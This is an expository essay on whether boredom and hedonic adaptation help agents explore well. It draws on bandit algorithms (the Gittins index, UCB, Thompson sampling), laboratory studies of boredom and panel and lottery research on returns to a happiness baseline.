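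Scully and Terenin use a game with boxes to show what the index adds to a simpler calculation. An agent has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. At the end it keeps the contents of one open box. The first closed box is equally likely to contain 14 or nothing. The second contains 18 with a probability of one fifth, and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one, it should choose the first, for an expected total of 11, compared with 10.6 for the second. But an agent that finds an empty box can still open the other. With that option, the expected total is 11.4 if it starts with the second box and 11.3 if it starts with the first. The index is 13 for the second box and 12 for the first, so it correctly ranks the second box higher.

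The value-of-information formula of Agrawal and colleagues also measures only the value of a single observation, so an agent whose boredom tracked it perfectly could still open the wrong box.

The index also greatly reduces computation. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains that treating all the options as one large decision problem makes the computation grow exponentially. Ten options that can each be in 100 states have 10²⁰ possible combinations. An agent that uses indices can deal with each option separately. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021), the computation then grows in proportion to the number of options times the cube of the number of states, which is roughly ten million steps in this example.

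### Two simpler rules

Gittins's work encouraged other researchers to look for index rules, in which an agent scores each option separately and plays the one with the highest score, as *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recounts. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which outscored the agents with aspiration levels in one of Dubey and colleagues' slot-machine games, is a rule of this kind. It needs no discount factor and no prior beliefs about the options. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a common version gives each option the score

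average payoff so far + √(2 ln(t) ÷ n),

where t is the total number of plays so far, n is the number of times the agent has played that option and ln is the natural logarithm. Amin and colleagues describe the principle behind such bonuses as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

Suppose an agent has played 100 times:

| | Plays | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
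| Option B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

The agent plays B, although A has scored higher on average, because ten plays give little information about how good B is. Each further play of B reduces its bonus. If B kept averaging exactly 0.5, the agent would play it 44 times in a row before returning to A. To make sure that B isn't the better option, the agent would give up an average of 4.4 points over those plays compared with playing A, if the two averages were accurate.

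Amin and colleagues classify Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, as probability matching, because the agent chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Each round, the agent draws one possible value for each option at random from its current beliefs and plays the option with the highest draw. Suppose that every play in the table won either 1 or nothing, and that the agent began by considering all winning rates equally likely. It would now believe that A's rate is probably between 0.5 and 0.7, while B's could easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent would therefore draw a higher value for B, and play it, about a quarter of the time. As it learned more, its beliefs would narrow and it would play the worse option less and less.

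Neither rule accounts for how much time is left. On the last play of a game, information has no value, so the agent should choose A. UCB would still select B, and Thompson sampling would select it a quarter of the time. A designer can fix this by making the agent ignore the rule on its last play, but choosing well when only a few plays remain requires a calculation more like Gittins's.

Thompson sampling can also spread exploration across a group. A commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* imagines a fleet of robots that share what they learn. Each robot picks one hypothesis about the world and acts on it single-mindedly until it succeeds or fails. The fleet explores well, although none of the robots has anything like curiosity or boredom.

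### When unused options change

Gittins's proof applies only if options don't change while the agent isn't using them. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2021) describes the unused options as frozen. The drifting slot machine violates this condition because its payout changes while the agent is playing the steady one. A restaurant that hires a new chef while a former customer eats elsewhere would violate it too.

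In games of repeated play, the agent must also discount later rewards at a fixed rate. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) notes that an exact index rule exists only for discounted rewards. When the discount factor is constant, the future looks the same from every round, so an option's index stays the same while the agent plays other options. With a deadline and no discounting, an untried option becomes less attractive as the rounds run out, because the agent has less time to use what it would learn. In the two-option example, the sure payment that makes the agent indifferent between the options falls from 9.09 with ten rounds left to 6.67 with two and 5 with one.

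Theorists call the problem of choosing among changing options the restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994; journal version 1999) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the restless bandit problem is complete for this class, a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every other problem in the class, which very few computer scientists think possible. The result holds even if the options change in a completely predictable way, so the difficulty doesn't come from randomness. The agent can no longer consider the options one at a time, because it has to plan around how they will all change together.

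This means that no practical rule is likely to be optimal in every changing world. That doesn't favour feelings over rules, because a brain has no fast method for the hardest cases either. If boredom works well in a changing world, it must be an approximation, and a rule can be one too. Particular cases may also be easy. Finding the best time to check the drifting slot machine, for instance, took only a short calculation.

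Peter Whittle, a mathematician who had found another proof of Gittins's result, extended the index to changing options. His index for an option is the smallest payment that would persuade the agent to leave it alone for one round. An agent that follows this index may not make the best possible choices, but it can consider each option separately. Scully and Terenin argue more generally that rules based on the Gittins index often perform well in problems where they are not optimal.

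UCB can also adapt if the agent counts only its recent plays. Suppose it counts its last 100 plays, ten of them on B. If it then ignores B until only two of those ten still count, B's bonus rises from 0.96 to 2.15. The growing bonus has the same effect as Agrawal and colleagues' clock for neglected places. But the designer has to decide how many plays to count, and the right number depends on how quickly the world changes. Boredom and adaptation also have to match the speed of change, so replacing them with a rule doesn't remove the problem.

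### Options that nobody has listed

All these rules need a list of options, and in everyday life there often isn't one. Someone stuck in a waiting room could read a magazine, talk to a stranger, count the ceiling tiles or invent a new game. UCB would be useless here because it gives every untried option an infinite bonus. The agent would have to try everything once before it could repeat anything, and it would never finish.

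One solution is to treat searching for a new option as an option itself. The agent in the game with payments from 0 to 100 did this, and it only needed to know how good new options tend to be. An agent in an unfamiliar world might not know that. The Gittins index is also less reliable when new options can appear. Scully and Terenin explain that choosing the option with the highest index remains optimal in some problems if new options arrive at random at a steady average rate, but not if they can arrive in any pattern.

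*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* addresses a related objection, that curiosity about an odd patch of soil might lead someone to buried treasure when calculation would give them no reason to dig. The supplement replies that people are more curious about some oddities than others because evolution has favoured instincts that tended to be useful. An AI could work out a policy from the same record of successes. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but look into discoloured soil only when this took few resources. It could also keep improving the policy, whereas human instincts have had little time to adjust to modern science. For example, the mathematics of lightning often bores students, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

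The reply works best for an agent that already has a lot of experience or can learn from someone else's. Another commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* asks how an AI would get to that point. A superintelligent agent could plan its explorations, but a drive that rewards exploring may be an effective way to teach it the necessary skills. This makes a drive most useful early in life. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that an AI might start with a curiosity drive and suggests that the AI might later replace it with a calculation.

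Boredom pushes an agent away from its current activity without directing it toward another, so it doesn't require a list of alternatives. An explicit rule can do the same if it monitors only what the agent is doing now.

### A rule that detects stalled learning

Suppose an agent records its average prediction error over every hundred steps of a task and moves to a different task if the average has fallen by less than 1% since the previous hundred. This lack of improvement is much like the cue that Geana's group linked to boredom. The rule would move the agent away from both mastered tasks and random noise. It requires almost no computation, and the agent doesn't need to estimate the value of any alternative.

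It is hard to say whether this rule replaces boredom or is a form of it. The rule compares actual progress with an expected level, much as Danckert and Elpidorou think a bored creature does with its engagement. But they also define boredom as an affective signal, and the rule doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Tyler would presumably call the rule boredom because it produces the right behaviour. By the definition in *The Unengaged Mind*, it isn't boredom unless the agent finds being stuck unpleasant.

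How the signal affects the agent's choices matters more than its name. In the UCB example, the agent stores the average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 separately from the bonuses. If it learns that its next play will be the last, it can ignore the bonuses and choose A. In the model by Chater and colleagues, boredom lowers the felt value of the present activity, for example from 6 to 2. An agent that had only the 2 couldn't tell whether the activity was unrewarding or was rewarding but left nothing more to learn. The agents with aspiration levels have a similar problem, since they learn from rewards that already include their dissatisfaction. An explicit rule is therefore easier to switch off when exploration would be a waste.

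But a rule can be worse than boredom if the agent has to obey it. The stall rule would send an air traffic controller away from a quiet screen, whereas a bored controller can decide to stay. To make the rule safe, a designer would have to let the agent check what it would lose by leaving and how much time remains to use what it learns. Each check adds computation and brings the rule closer to a full calculation of the value of information.

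The rule also would not give an agent the love of novelty that Yudkowsky wants to preserve. If the agent became certain that no task had anything left to teach it, it could delete the rule and lose nothing it cared about, whereas someone who valued novelty for its own sake would still have lost something. An AI could in principle have a feeling of boredom as well as a rule, but *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, argues that it would find different things boring than people do.

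The case for replacing feelings with explicit rules is strongest when an agent knows its options, how they change and how much time it has. It can then calculate when to explore, and a feeling could only add errors. With less knowledge, the agent has to rely on easily computed cues such as stalled learning. A rule built around those cues may avoid the unpleasantness of boredom, but it will work in much the same way and make some of the same mistakes.

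## Does boredom make people and animals explore well?

A rule that detects stalled learning could serve much of the same function as boredom, so the case for keeping the feeling depends partly on how well it serves the people and animals that have it. Boredom could make them explore more without making them explore better. In the earlier choice between a sure 6 and an untried option, someone who became more willing to try the untried option would gain on average with ten rounds left but lose on average with one round left. An experiment can show that boredom improves exploration only if it measures what people earn or learn as a result, and few experiments on boredom do.

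### Predicting a machine's numbers

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) reported three experiments that link boredom to information. In the first, 25 Princeton undergraduates spent about an hour predicting numbers between 0 and 100 that a virtual machine produced. They played 24 games of 30 predictions each and earned more points for closer predictions. Every few predictions, they rated their boredom on a slider.

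The games came in three kinds. Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, gives the average boredom ratings:

| Game | How it worked | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The screen showed each number before the player predicted it | 80 |
| Random | Every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely | 63 |
| Gaussian | Numbers clustered around a fixed average that the player could learn | 41 |

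Players could learn something useful only in the Gaussian games, which bored them least. In the Random games, boredom started near the Gaussian level and ended near the Certain level, presumably because players needed several attempts to discover that there was no pattern. Boredom also rose over time in all three kinds of game.

Boredom was higher in games where prediction errors changed less. Geana and colleagues report that the change in error accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom, while the thesis reports 58% for what appears to be the same experiment. Both figures come from averages over groups of games, which hide much of the variation between individual games, so the link for any single game is probably weaker.

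The Certain games gave players the most points, since anyone could copy the number on the screen, yet they were the most boring. This fits the idea that boredom depends on information alone better than the idea that it depends on the total of reward and the value of information. But copying a number also takes almost no attention, so Westgate and Wilson's model predicts the same result. Because players couldn't leave a game, the experiment shows when boredom arises but not what people do about it.

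### Giving up pay to leave

The second experiment also let players leave a game at any time by pressing a button. This started a new game, which was equally likely to be of any kind. A game could now last for 100 predictions, and the session took about 50 minutes however many games they played. Geana and colleagues paid 20 undergraduates $12 each, plus a bonus of up to $7 for accurate predictions.

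To earn the most, a player should have stayed in every Certain game until it ended and left the others quickly. Anyone who left a Certain game would meet an average of two less rewarding games before the next one. But nobody stayed in any game for all 100 predictions. Players stayed longest in the Gaussian games and left the Certain games about as soon as the Random ones. They were also more likely to leave after a single prediction in a Certain game than in either of the other kinds.

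Geana estimates that this behaviour cost players about $1 to $2, a seventh to nearly a third of the largest possible bonus. A bigger reward might not have kept them in place. In a pilot test also described in the thesis, people offered as much as $40 for a monotonous vigilance task still quit too early to maximise their earnings.

Here people explored more and earned less. Geana and colleagues suggest that seeing many games may have helped players tell Random games from Gaussian ones sooner. That might justify leaving other games, but a player could recognise a Certain game at once and had nothing to gain by leaving it. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people may have acquired a general tendency, through evolution or experience, to leave activities that teach them nothing. This tendency could be useful in most of life but reduce earnings in a game where the dullest option pays best.

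The players in this experiment didn't rate their boredom, so its role has to be inferred from the first experiment. The sample was also small, and its exact size is unclear because one reported test implies 24 players instead of 20.

### Waiting for something better

In the third experiment, 40 undergraduates played the Horizon Task for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Ten expected to watch an interesting YouTube video, and ten expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The rest expected a colour-matching game or more slot machines. The researchers reminded everyone three times about the second task.

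The students waiting for the video found the slot machines more boring than did those waiting to count words, although both groups played the same game. If the reported test compared the two groups of ten, the difference was about 2.3 standard deviations. That is six times the difference Struk and colleagues found when they put 228 students in rooms with or without forbidden toys, so it is probably an overestimate. Still, in both experiments, better alternatives made the present activity more boring.

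Geana and colleagues also found that more bored players explored more. In games with six free choices, these players gave more weight to information about the less familiar machine and chose more erratically. The reported statistics imply that boredom accounted for about 15% of the differences in exploration between players. In games with one free choice, the figure was about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Geana sees this contrast as a sign that boredom acts through an adaptive mechanism, since information is useful only when more choices remain. But the study had too few players for the gap between the two figures to show that the link between boredom and exploration differs between long and short games.

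The link is also a correlation, so boredom may have made people explore, or people who played erratically may have found the game less engaging. If boredom was the cause, its influence was partly misplaced, because the video would start at the same time whichever machine a player chose. Geana and colleagues accept that the second task had no bearing on the value of exploring in the first. They suggest that people estimate how good their alternatives are overall and then apply this estimate to choices where it isn't relevant. Some players may still have benefited from exploring more in the longer games, but the analysis covered only how often people explored and didn't test whether the bored players won more.

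### Leaving at the right time

The last experiment in Geana's thesis comes closest to testing whether people explore well. Twenty people controlled an archer and guessed where enemies would appear on a screen. The enemies came in seven waves of up to 35, and each wave appeared around its own average position. These averages were scattered around the place where a final enemy would appear. Hitting an ordinary enemy earned 1 point and hitting the final enemy earned 30, but players had only one shot at the final enemy. They had 150 arrows for the seven waves and could leave a wave for the next at any time.

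The game has the same structure as the patch model that Geana's group built, in which an efficient agent leaves early patches quickly and stays longer in later ones. People also left early waves quickly and stayed longer with later ones, and their first shots were more accurate at later waves.

This exploration was well timed, but it is hard to attribute to boredom. The archers didn't rate how bored they were, and anyone who saved arrows at first would have had more to use later, whatever their reasons. Geana also says it isn't yet established whether the people who explored more in early waves were more accurate in later ones. Boredom usually grows with time on a task, as it did in the number-prediction game, but the archers became more willing to stay.

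### Choosing cockroaches

Other experiments test whether boredom can make people choose something they expect to dislike. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three such experiments by the psychologists Shane Bench and Heather Lench.

In the first study, 55 students looked at the same neutral images several times. They could then see more neutral images or switch to new, unpleasant ones, such as images of cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and students who were more bored were more likely to switch.

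The second experiment provides better evidence that boredom caused the choice, because it assigned people to the boring task at random. Some of the 150 participants looked at repeated neutral images for about 12 minutes, while others saw them briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between a new set of unpleasant images and a new set of neutral ones. Those who had spent longer viewing the repeated images chose the unpleasant set more often. They also reported a stronger wish for something new, which helped explain their choice.

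In the third experiment, 145 people became bored by either pleasant or unpleasant images. They then chose among four new sets, one similar to what they had seen and three different. More than 70% chose a different set, but people choosing at random would have done so 75% of the time. The direction of the choices is more informative, because people bored by pleasant images often chose more negative ones, while people bored by unpleasant images tended to switch to more positive ones. Bench therefore uses "novel" to mean emotionally different from the present state, not necessarily new.

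*The meaning of boredom* (Lench, 2016) reports that bored people were more likely to choose new negative images over familiar positive ones, and concludes that boredom is so unpleasant that people would rather look at something disgusting. But disgusting pictures may simply be more interesting than pictures of a leaf or a light bulb. Either way, the results are consistent with an urge for change that can outweigh pleasure.

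Explorers benefit from being willing to accept bad experiences, because an untried option may bring no reward. But the purpose of taking that risk is to choose better later, and these participants made only one choice. Bench and Lench also didn't test whether the new images relieved participants' boredom or improved their mood. The experiments therefore show that participants explored more, but not whether they benefited from it. Bench thinks boredom helps in some circumstances and harms in others.

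### Electric shocks in an empty room

The most famous example of boredom leading to an unpleasant choice comes from a 2014 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, which Danckert and Elpidorou describe. People sat in an empty room with nothing to do but think or give themselves an electric shock. All of them had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay not to feel it again, yet some shocked themselves anyway. In later experiments by other researchers, people shocked themselves more often when bored than when sad, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

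The shocks are poor evidence of exploration. The participants already knew what a shock felt like, so they could learn little from another, and what they learned was unlikely to improve a later choice. Danckert and Elpidorou think the result may reflect high opportunity costs, but they admit it isn't clear why these should make people hurt themselves.

The empty room may partly explain why people pressed the shock button. If almost any new information satisfies boredom, as in Seiler and Dan's comparison with hunger, a room with only a shock button offers few ways to satisfy it. The same drive may look quite sensible when the choices are harmless. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people chose between two options that came with more or less monotonous sights or sounds. The paper concludes that their choices depended on how unpredictable their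 experience had been. Neither study gave people anything useful to discover, so neither can show that boredom makes people explore better.

### Mink and rats

Animals can't rate their boredom, so researchers must infer it from behaviour. Geana and colleagues cite a 2012 study of mink by Meagher and Mason as evidence that boredom prompts a search for new stimulation. This would mean that bored animals explore more. To show that they also explore better, an experiment would have to give them something worth finding, such as a richer source of food, and check whether they found it sooner than animals that weren't bored. The reasoning would also be circular if researchers called a mink bored because it seeks stimulation, then used boredom to explain why it does so.

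Experiments with rats suggest that animals also respond to alternatives they can't reach. According to Geana, Fowler, who worked on exploration in the 1950s and 1960s, suggested that rats aware of varied stimuli elsewhere switch more among the options they have and leave sooner when new ones become available. This resembles the behavior of the students who explored slot machines while waiting for a video. Leaving sooner when something new becomes available may well be useful, but it's not obvious that switching among familiar options because of something out of reach is useful too.

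### A push without a direction

Danckert and Elpidorou think that neither a need for novelty nor rising opportunity costs can explain boredom. New things can be boring when they mean nothing to a person, like experimental art or speech in a foreign language, and regular family meals can be meaningful without being new. An opportunity-cost signal is too blunt, because people sometimes have to carry on with a task, such as filing a tax return, despite having better things to do.

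In their own account, boredom signals that mental engagement has left a desired range, and exploring is only one way to bring it back. A bored student could also get more out of an exercise without leaving it, by concentrating harder, turning it into a game or finding a reason to care about it. Westgate (2019) makes a similar point by comparing boredom to pain, which alerts people to a problem but may have good or bad results depending on how they respond.

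Despite their disagreement with Geana and colleagues, Danckert and Elpidorou also link boredom to how quickly prediction errors are changing, so both accounts predict that people will find the Certain and Random games duller than the Gaussian ones. Danckert and Elpidorou also use boredom to explain why animals explore. If brains constantly try to reduce prediction error, as some theories claim, an animal should settle in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected ever happens. They propose that boredom drives the animal out, because a fully predictable place leaves no errors to reduce and so provides no engagement.

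They therefore accept that boredom motivates exploration, but they object that the feeling doesn't specify what to do next, so the quality of the exploration depends on something else, such as curiosity, knowledge of the alternatives or luck.

### People who are often bored

Boredom doesn't seem to lead people reliably to better activities, since those who feel it most often struggle to find them. Danckert and Elpidorou report that highly boredom-prone people express a stronger preference for novelty but often suffer from a "failure to launch". They recognise that they want to do something but don't start, or they settle for activities they find unsatisfying.

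When bored people do act, the results may be harmful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who were high in boredom proneness and low in self-control were more likely to break social distancing rules, even a year after the restrictions began. Danckert and Elpidorou also cite work by Yakobi and Danckert that links boredom proneness to noisy decision-making but not to risk-taking. Noisy choices can be a crude way of exploring, as in the Horizon Task, but they can also be mistakes.

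This evidence counts only indirectly against boredom as a guide, because it concerns boredom proneness, a trait, rather than momentary boredom. In Bench and Lench's first experiment, momentary boredom predicted who chose the unpleasant images, but boredom proneness did not. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom-prone people may find too few activities engaging, or may misjudge how valuable an activity is and how much progress they are making. In either case, the problem would lie in how these people set or apply the standard, and the same signal might work well in others. The cause could also run the other way, since people who struggle to start things for some other reason will often be bored.

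Momentary boredom can also worsen people's performance on a task without prompting them to leave it, so that they are neither exploiting the task nor exploring alternatives. In a study of sustained attention that Danckert and Elpidorou cite, early mistakes were followed by greater boredom, and later in the task, greater boredom was followed by more mistakes.

### Switching videos

A bored person with a phone can explore with almost no effort. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht tested whether this helps. They first gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of boring videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. People skipped to the next video a median of eight times in the boring set and four times in the interesting one, which supports the idea that boredom makes people look elsewhere.

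The researchers then compared viewing with and without the freedom to switch. Participants rated their boredom from 1 to 7:

| What participants did | Participants | No switching | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined watching videos | 231 | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Watched documentaries and could skip to the next | 159 | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Watched one documentary and could skip within it | 166 | 3.02 | 3.47 |
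| Watched YouTube videos of their own choice | 174 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Switching made people more bored when they watched videos, although they had expected it to make them less bored and 81% had said they would prefer to have the option. The effects were small (0.25, 0.23 and 0.16 standard deviations), and the results were less conclusive for online articles and for people from outside the university.

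These results matter because a regulator should switch itself off once it has corrected the problem, as a thermostat turns off the heating when the room is warm enough. If boredom leads to switching and switching leads to more boredom, the signal strengthens itself. Tam and Inzlicht suggest this might happen because every switch interrupts a person's attention, and because knowing about other videos raises the value of what a person gives up by watching the current one.

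Bored people explored more and did slightly worse in these experiments, but they had little to gain by switching, because the researchers had deliberately chosen documentaries that were about equally interesting. The experiments therefore measure the harm of exploring with most of the benefit removed. On YouTube, where people could look for something they liked better, the increase in boredom was smallest, and people were almost equally satisfied with and without switching (5.17 and 5.19 out of 7). Locking the controls may also have made the other videos easier to forget, much as an empty room was less boring than one full of forbidden toys.

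Tam and Inzlicht also cite evidence from ordinary life, a study by Dora and colleagues that recorded people's boredom and smartphone use every hour at work. People were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, and they reported more boredom afterwards. Because the study did not assign phone use, the increase in boredom may also have come from their work becoming duller.

### Whether self-control can correct the push

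Bieleke and Wolff (2021), in *It's not a bug, it's boredom*, offer a way to defend boredom despite such failures. They were responding to the psychologist George Ainslie, whose account of willpower centres on how people continually revalue rewards. They argue that boredom causes this revaluation and makes people lean towards exploration, so people need willpower to balance exploration against exploitation. Suppressing the urge to explore is then a useful part of the system, and boredom should be judged together with the self-control that restrains it.

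Boredom can be useful on average even if most of the moves it prompts are mistakes. Suppose it makes someone leave ten activities. Three of the moves gain 10 points each and the other seven lose 2 each, for a net gain of 16. If self-control prevented four of the bad moves, and the effort took away 1 point each time, the total would rise to 20. But if it also prevented one of the good moves, with the same effort, the total would fall to 9. Self-control therefore improves on boredom only if the person has some idea which moves are mistakes.

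The pandemic findings fit this account, since the people most likely to break the rules combined a strong push with weak restraint. Restraint takes effort, and *How Effortful Is Boredom*, which studied this effort by measuring people's pupils, recommends that researchers treat boredom as a possible confound in self-control experiments. Someone who seems worn out by a simple task may have spent their effort resisting the urge to leave it.

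The defence is also hard to test. If supporters credit boredom when exploration turns out well and blame weak willpower when it turns out badly, no result can count against them. They would need to show that boredom's push to explore helps on average in the situations people usually meet. Laboratory experiments can't easily settle this, because leaving has little or no benefit in many of them. Researchers would have to study everyday decisions, such as changing jobs, courses or hobbies, and measure what people gained and gave up.

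### Measuring boredom and exploration together

More recent experiments record feelings and choices at closer intervals. In *Temporal dynamics of boredom during slot machine gambling*, Wu and Clark (2026) had 66 undergraduates play a simulated slot machine for 25 minutes and choose their own bets. The students made 12,532 bets in total. Data like these can show whether people change how they bet as they become bored. They are less useful for judging whether people explore well, because trying different bets on an ordinary slot machine doesn't teach a player how to win.

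The *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model* (2026) uses a task that gives participants something to learn. They explore a hidden graph by choosing an input and seeing the output, and later make predictions about it. In one experiment they rate their enjoyment as they explore eight kinds of graph, and in another they choose which kind looks most enjoyable to explore. They receive no reward for performance, so their enjoyment may partly reflect how worthwhile the exploration feels. Because participants make predictions, this kind of design could relate their enjoyment to how much they learn. But it measures enjoyment rather than boredom, and a person can enjoy something only mildly without wanting to leave it.

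A stronger test could combine these methods. Researchers could show half the participants repeated pictures of leaves and light bulbs for 12 minutes, as Bench and Lench did, and then ask everyone to play the archer game. If boredom only makes people restless, the bored group should leave every wave sooner and score fewer points. If boredom helps people explore well, the bored group should leave mainly the early waves sooner and hit the final enemy more often.

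## Do people return to a baseline of happiness, and does it keep them striving?

Hedonic adaptation can keep people searching only if their feelings return towards a baseline after a change and this return makes them try for more. Psychologists have studied the return for almost fifty years, but few researchers have tested what people do as their pleasure fades. Research on boredom has a similar gap, as experiments rarely check whether people gain anything by looking elsewhere.

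### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people with paralysis from accidents and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday activities such as talking with a friend.

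Diener and colleagues recalculated the difference in happiness between the accident victims and the comparison group and found that it was about 0.75 standard deviations, which is large. Many psychologists had concluded that people adapt to almost anything. The accident victims scored above the middle of the scale, which surprised people who had expected them to be miserable. Their scores show that outsiders misjudge life with a disability, but not that the victims had recovered their earlier happiness.

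The result for the winners is also weak, because the study had only 22 people in each group. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a difference of half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a lasting gain. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, add that the comparison group was partly self-selected.

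### Following the same people for years

Panel studies avoid some of these problems by asking the same people about their lives every year, so that researchers can compare each person's answers before and after an event. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people to study marriage and widowhood. Later work covered other events and added a British panel. The average results, as Diener and colleagues and the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describe them, differ greatly between events:

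| Event | What happened to life satisfaction on average |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Rose, then returned to its earlier level within about two years |
| Death of a spouse | Took about eight years to recover, and not quite completely |
| Divorce | Changed for the long term |
| Unemployment | Stayed lower, even after people found new jobs |
| Complete disability | Stayed 1.2 standard deviations lower, with very little recovery over an average of seven years |

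People varied widely around these averages. Many years after their wedding, some were still happier than before and others were less happy, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. The average return to baseline therefore doesn't mean that a typical person returned to theirs. People who had been less satisfied before marrying gained the most in the long run, perhaps because they had less company and support to begin with.

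The baseline also moves. Diener and colleagues cite a study that compared Germans' life satisfaction in the first and last five years of a 17-year period. Satisfaction changed significantly for about a quarter of participants, and by roughly two standard deviations or more for 9%.

Other researchers have found more adaptation in similar data. Graham and Oswald (2010) report in *Hedonic capital, adaptation and resilience* that Clark and colleagues could not reject complete adaptation for five of the six events they studied. Widowed women were statistically indistinguishable from their earlier selves after two years, far sooner than the eight years in the table. Part of the disagreement may arise because only a few hundred people in a panel may go through a particular event, and with so few, researchers can miss a gap that is still there. But both groups of researchers agree that most people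 recover much of the happiness they lose when a spouse dies, so adaptation clearly happens, though it isn't the automatic and complete process that Brickman and Campbell described.

### Money and other goods

The economist Richard Easterlin argued in *Explaining Happiness* (2003) that people adapt more fully to money than to family life and health. As people's incomes rise, so do the incomes they think they need, and they compare themselves with neighbours whose incomes are rising too. A happy marriage or a serious disability has a more lasting effect on happiness. Easterlin thought people don't foresee this difference, so adaptation keeps them striving for more money, and they spend too much time earning it and too little with their families.

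Some panel data support the claim that people adapt to changes in income. Graham and Oswald describe a study in which Di Tella and colleagues followed 8,000 people in Germany between 1984 and 2000 and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to a change in income after four years. The effect of gains in status on happiness lasted. In the first year, a rise of one standard deviation in status raised happiness about as much as a rise of half a standard deviation in income. Over four years, it raised happiness as much as a rise of more than three standard deviations in income, because the effect of income had mostly faded.

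Lotteries provide a better test because prizes come by chance, while a pay rise often comes with longer hours or a new job. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over more than a decade. Galiani and colleagues also cite two British studies that found continuing gains among winners.

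The Swedish lottery winners' gains in happiness and mental health were smaller than their gains in life satisfaction. People may judge that their lives are better without feeling happier day to day. Luhmann and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 188 publications likewise found that most life events affect people's judgments of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings. This matters for the theories of Rayo and Becker and of Dubey and colleagues because the signal that adapts in those theories is a feeling that guides choice, whereas most of the long panel studies measured judgments.

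### A new house in the slums

Galiani and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing both adaptation and striving. A charity called TECHO builds simple houses for very poor families in Latin America. Each is a single room of 18 square metres with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor. It has no kitchen, bathroom or running water, but it replaces a shack of cardboard, tin and plastic on bare earth. The house costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that.

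The charity couldn't build for everyone, so it chose families by lottery in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. It built in 29 settlements first and in the other 45 some months later. The researchers then surveyed all the settlements in each country at about the same time, when the first group of families had lived in their houses for an average of 24 months and the second group for 16.

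After 16 months, families who had been offered a house were about 40% more likely than other families in their settlement to be satisfied with their quality of life. After 24 months, the gain was 60% smaller. Satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain followed the same pattern, with initial gains of 54% to 97% that later shrank by roughly half. The families were still more satisfied than their neighbours, so they had adapted only partly. The remaining gain, about a quarter of a standard deviation, matched the difference in satisfaction between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes differed by $125 per person, more than twice the average income of $55.

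This result is surprising because Frederick and Loewenstein, among others, had suggested that people don't adapt to improvements in how well their basic needs are met. The researchers also checked whether the houses had deteriorated, and found that measured housing quality was no lower after 24 months than after 16.

An important weakness of the study is that it compares two groups of families at different stages rather than following the same families from month 16 to month 24. The charity didn't choose at random which settlements to build in first, although the two groups had similar incomes, housing and satisfaction beforehand. A later summary of *The Half-Life of Happiness* estimates that the gain shrank by 20% a month and forecasts that it would vanish after 28 months. That forecast is less reliable than the measurement, because a steady decline of 20% a month would have removed about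 80% of the gain in eight months, and the researchers measured a loss of only 60%.

### Satisfaction fell, but ambition didn't rise

If fading pleasure keeps people striving, the families with new houses should have started to want something better as their satisfaction fell. *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) tested this in the same settlements by asking people to choose between staying as they were, getting a better house and their own land in the same slum, moving to another slum, and getting a better house and land elsewhere.

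The families' aspirations hardly changed. In the urban slums, about 13% of the families who would be offered a house wanted to improve their housing beforehand, and about 16% wanted a better house in the same slum at the follow-up, though the two surveys worded the question differently. Aspirations were also no higher after 24 months than after 16, although satisfaction was much lower. Across all the families, satisfaction with life was at most weakly correlated with aspirations (between 0 and 0.15). The new houses had no detectable effect on income, savings, assets or work at either stage.

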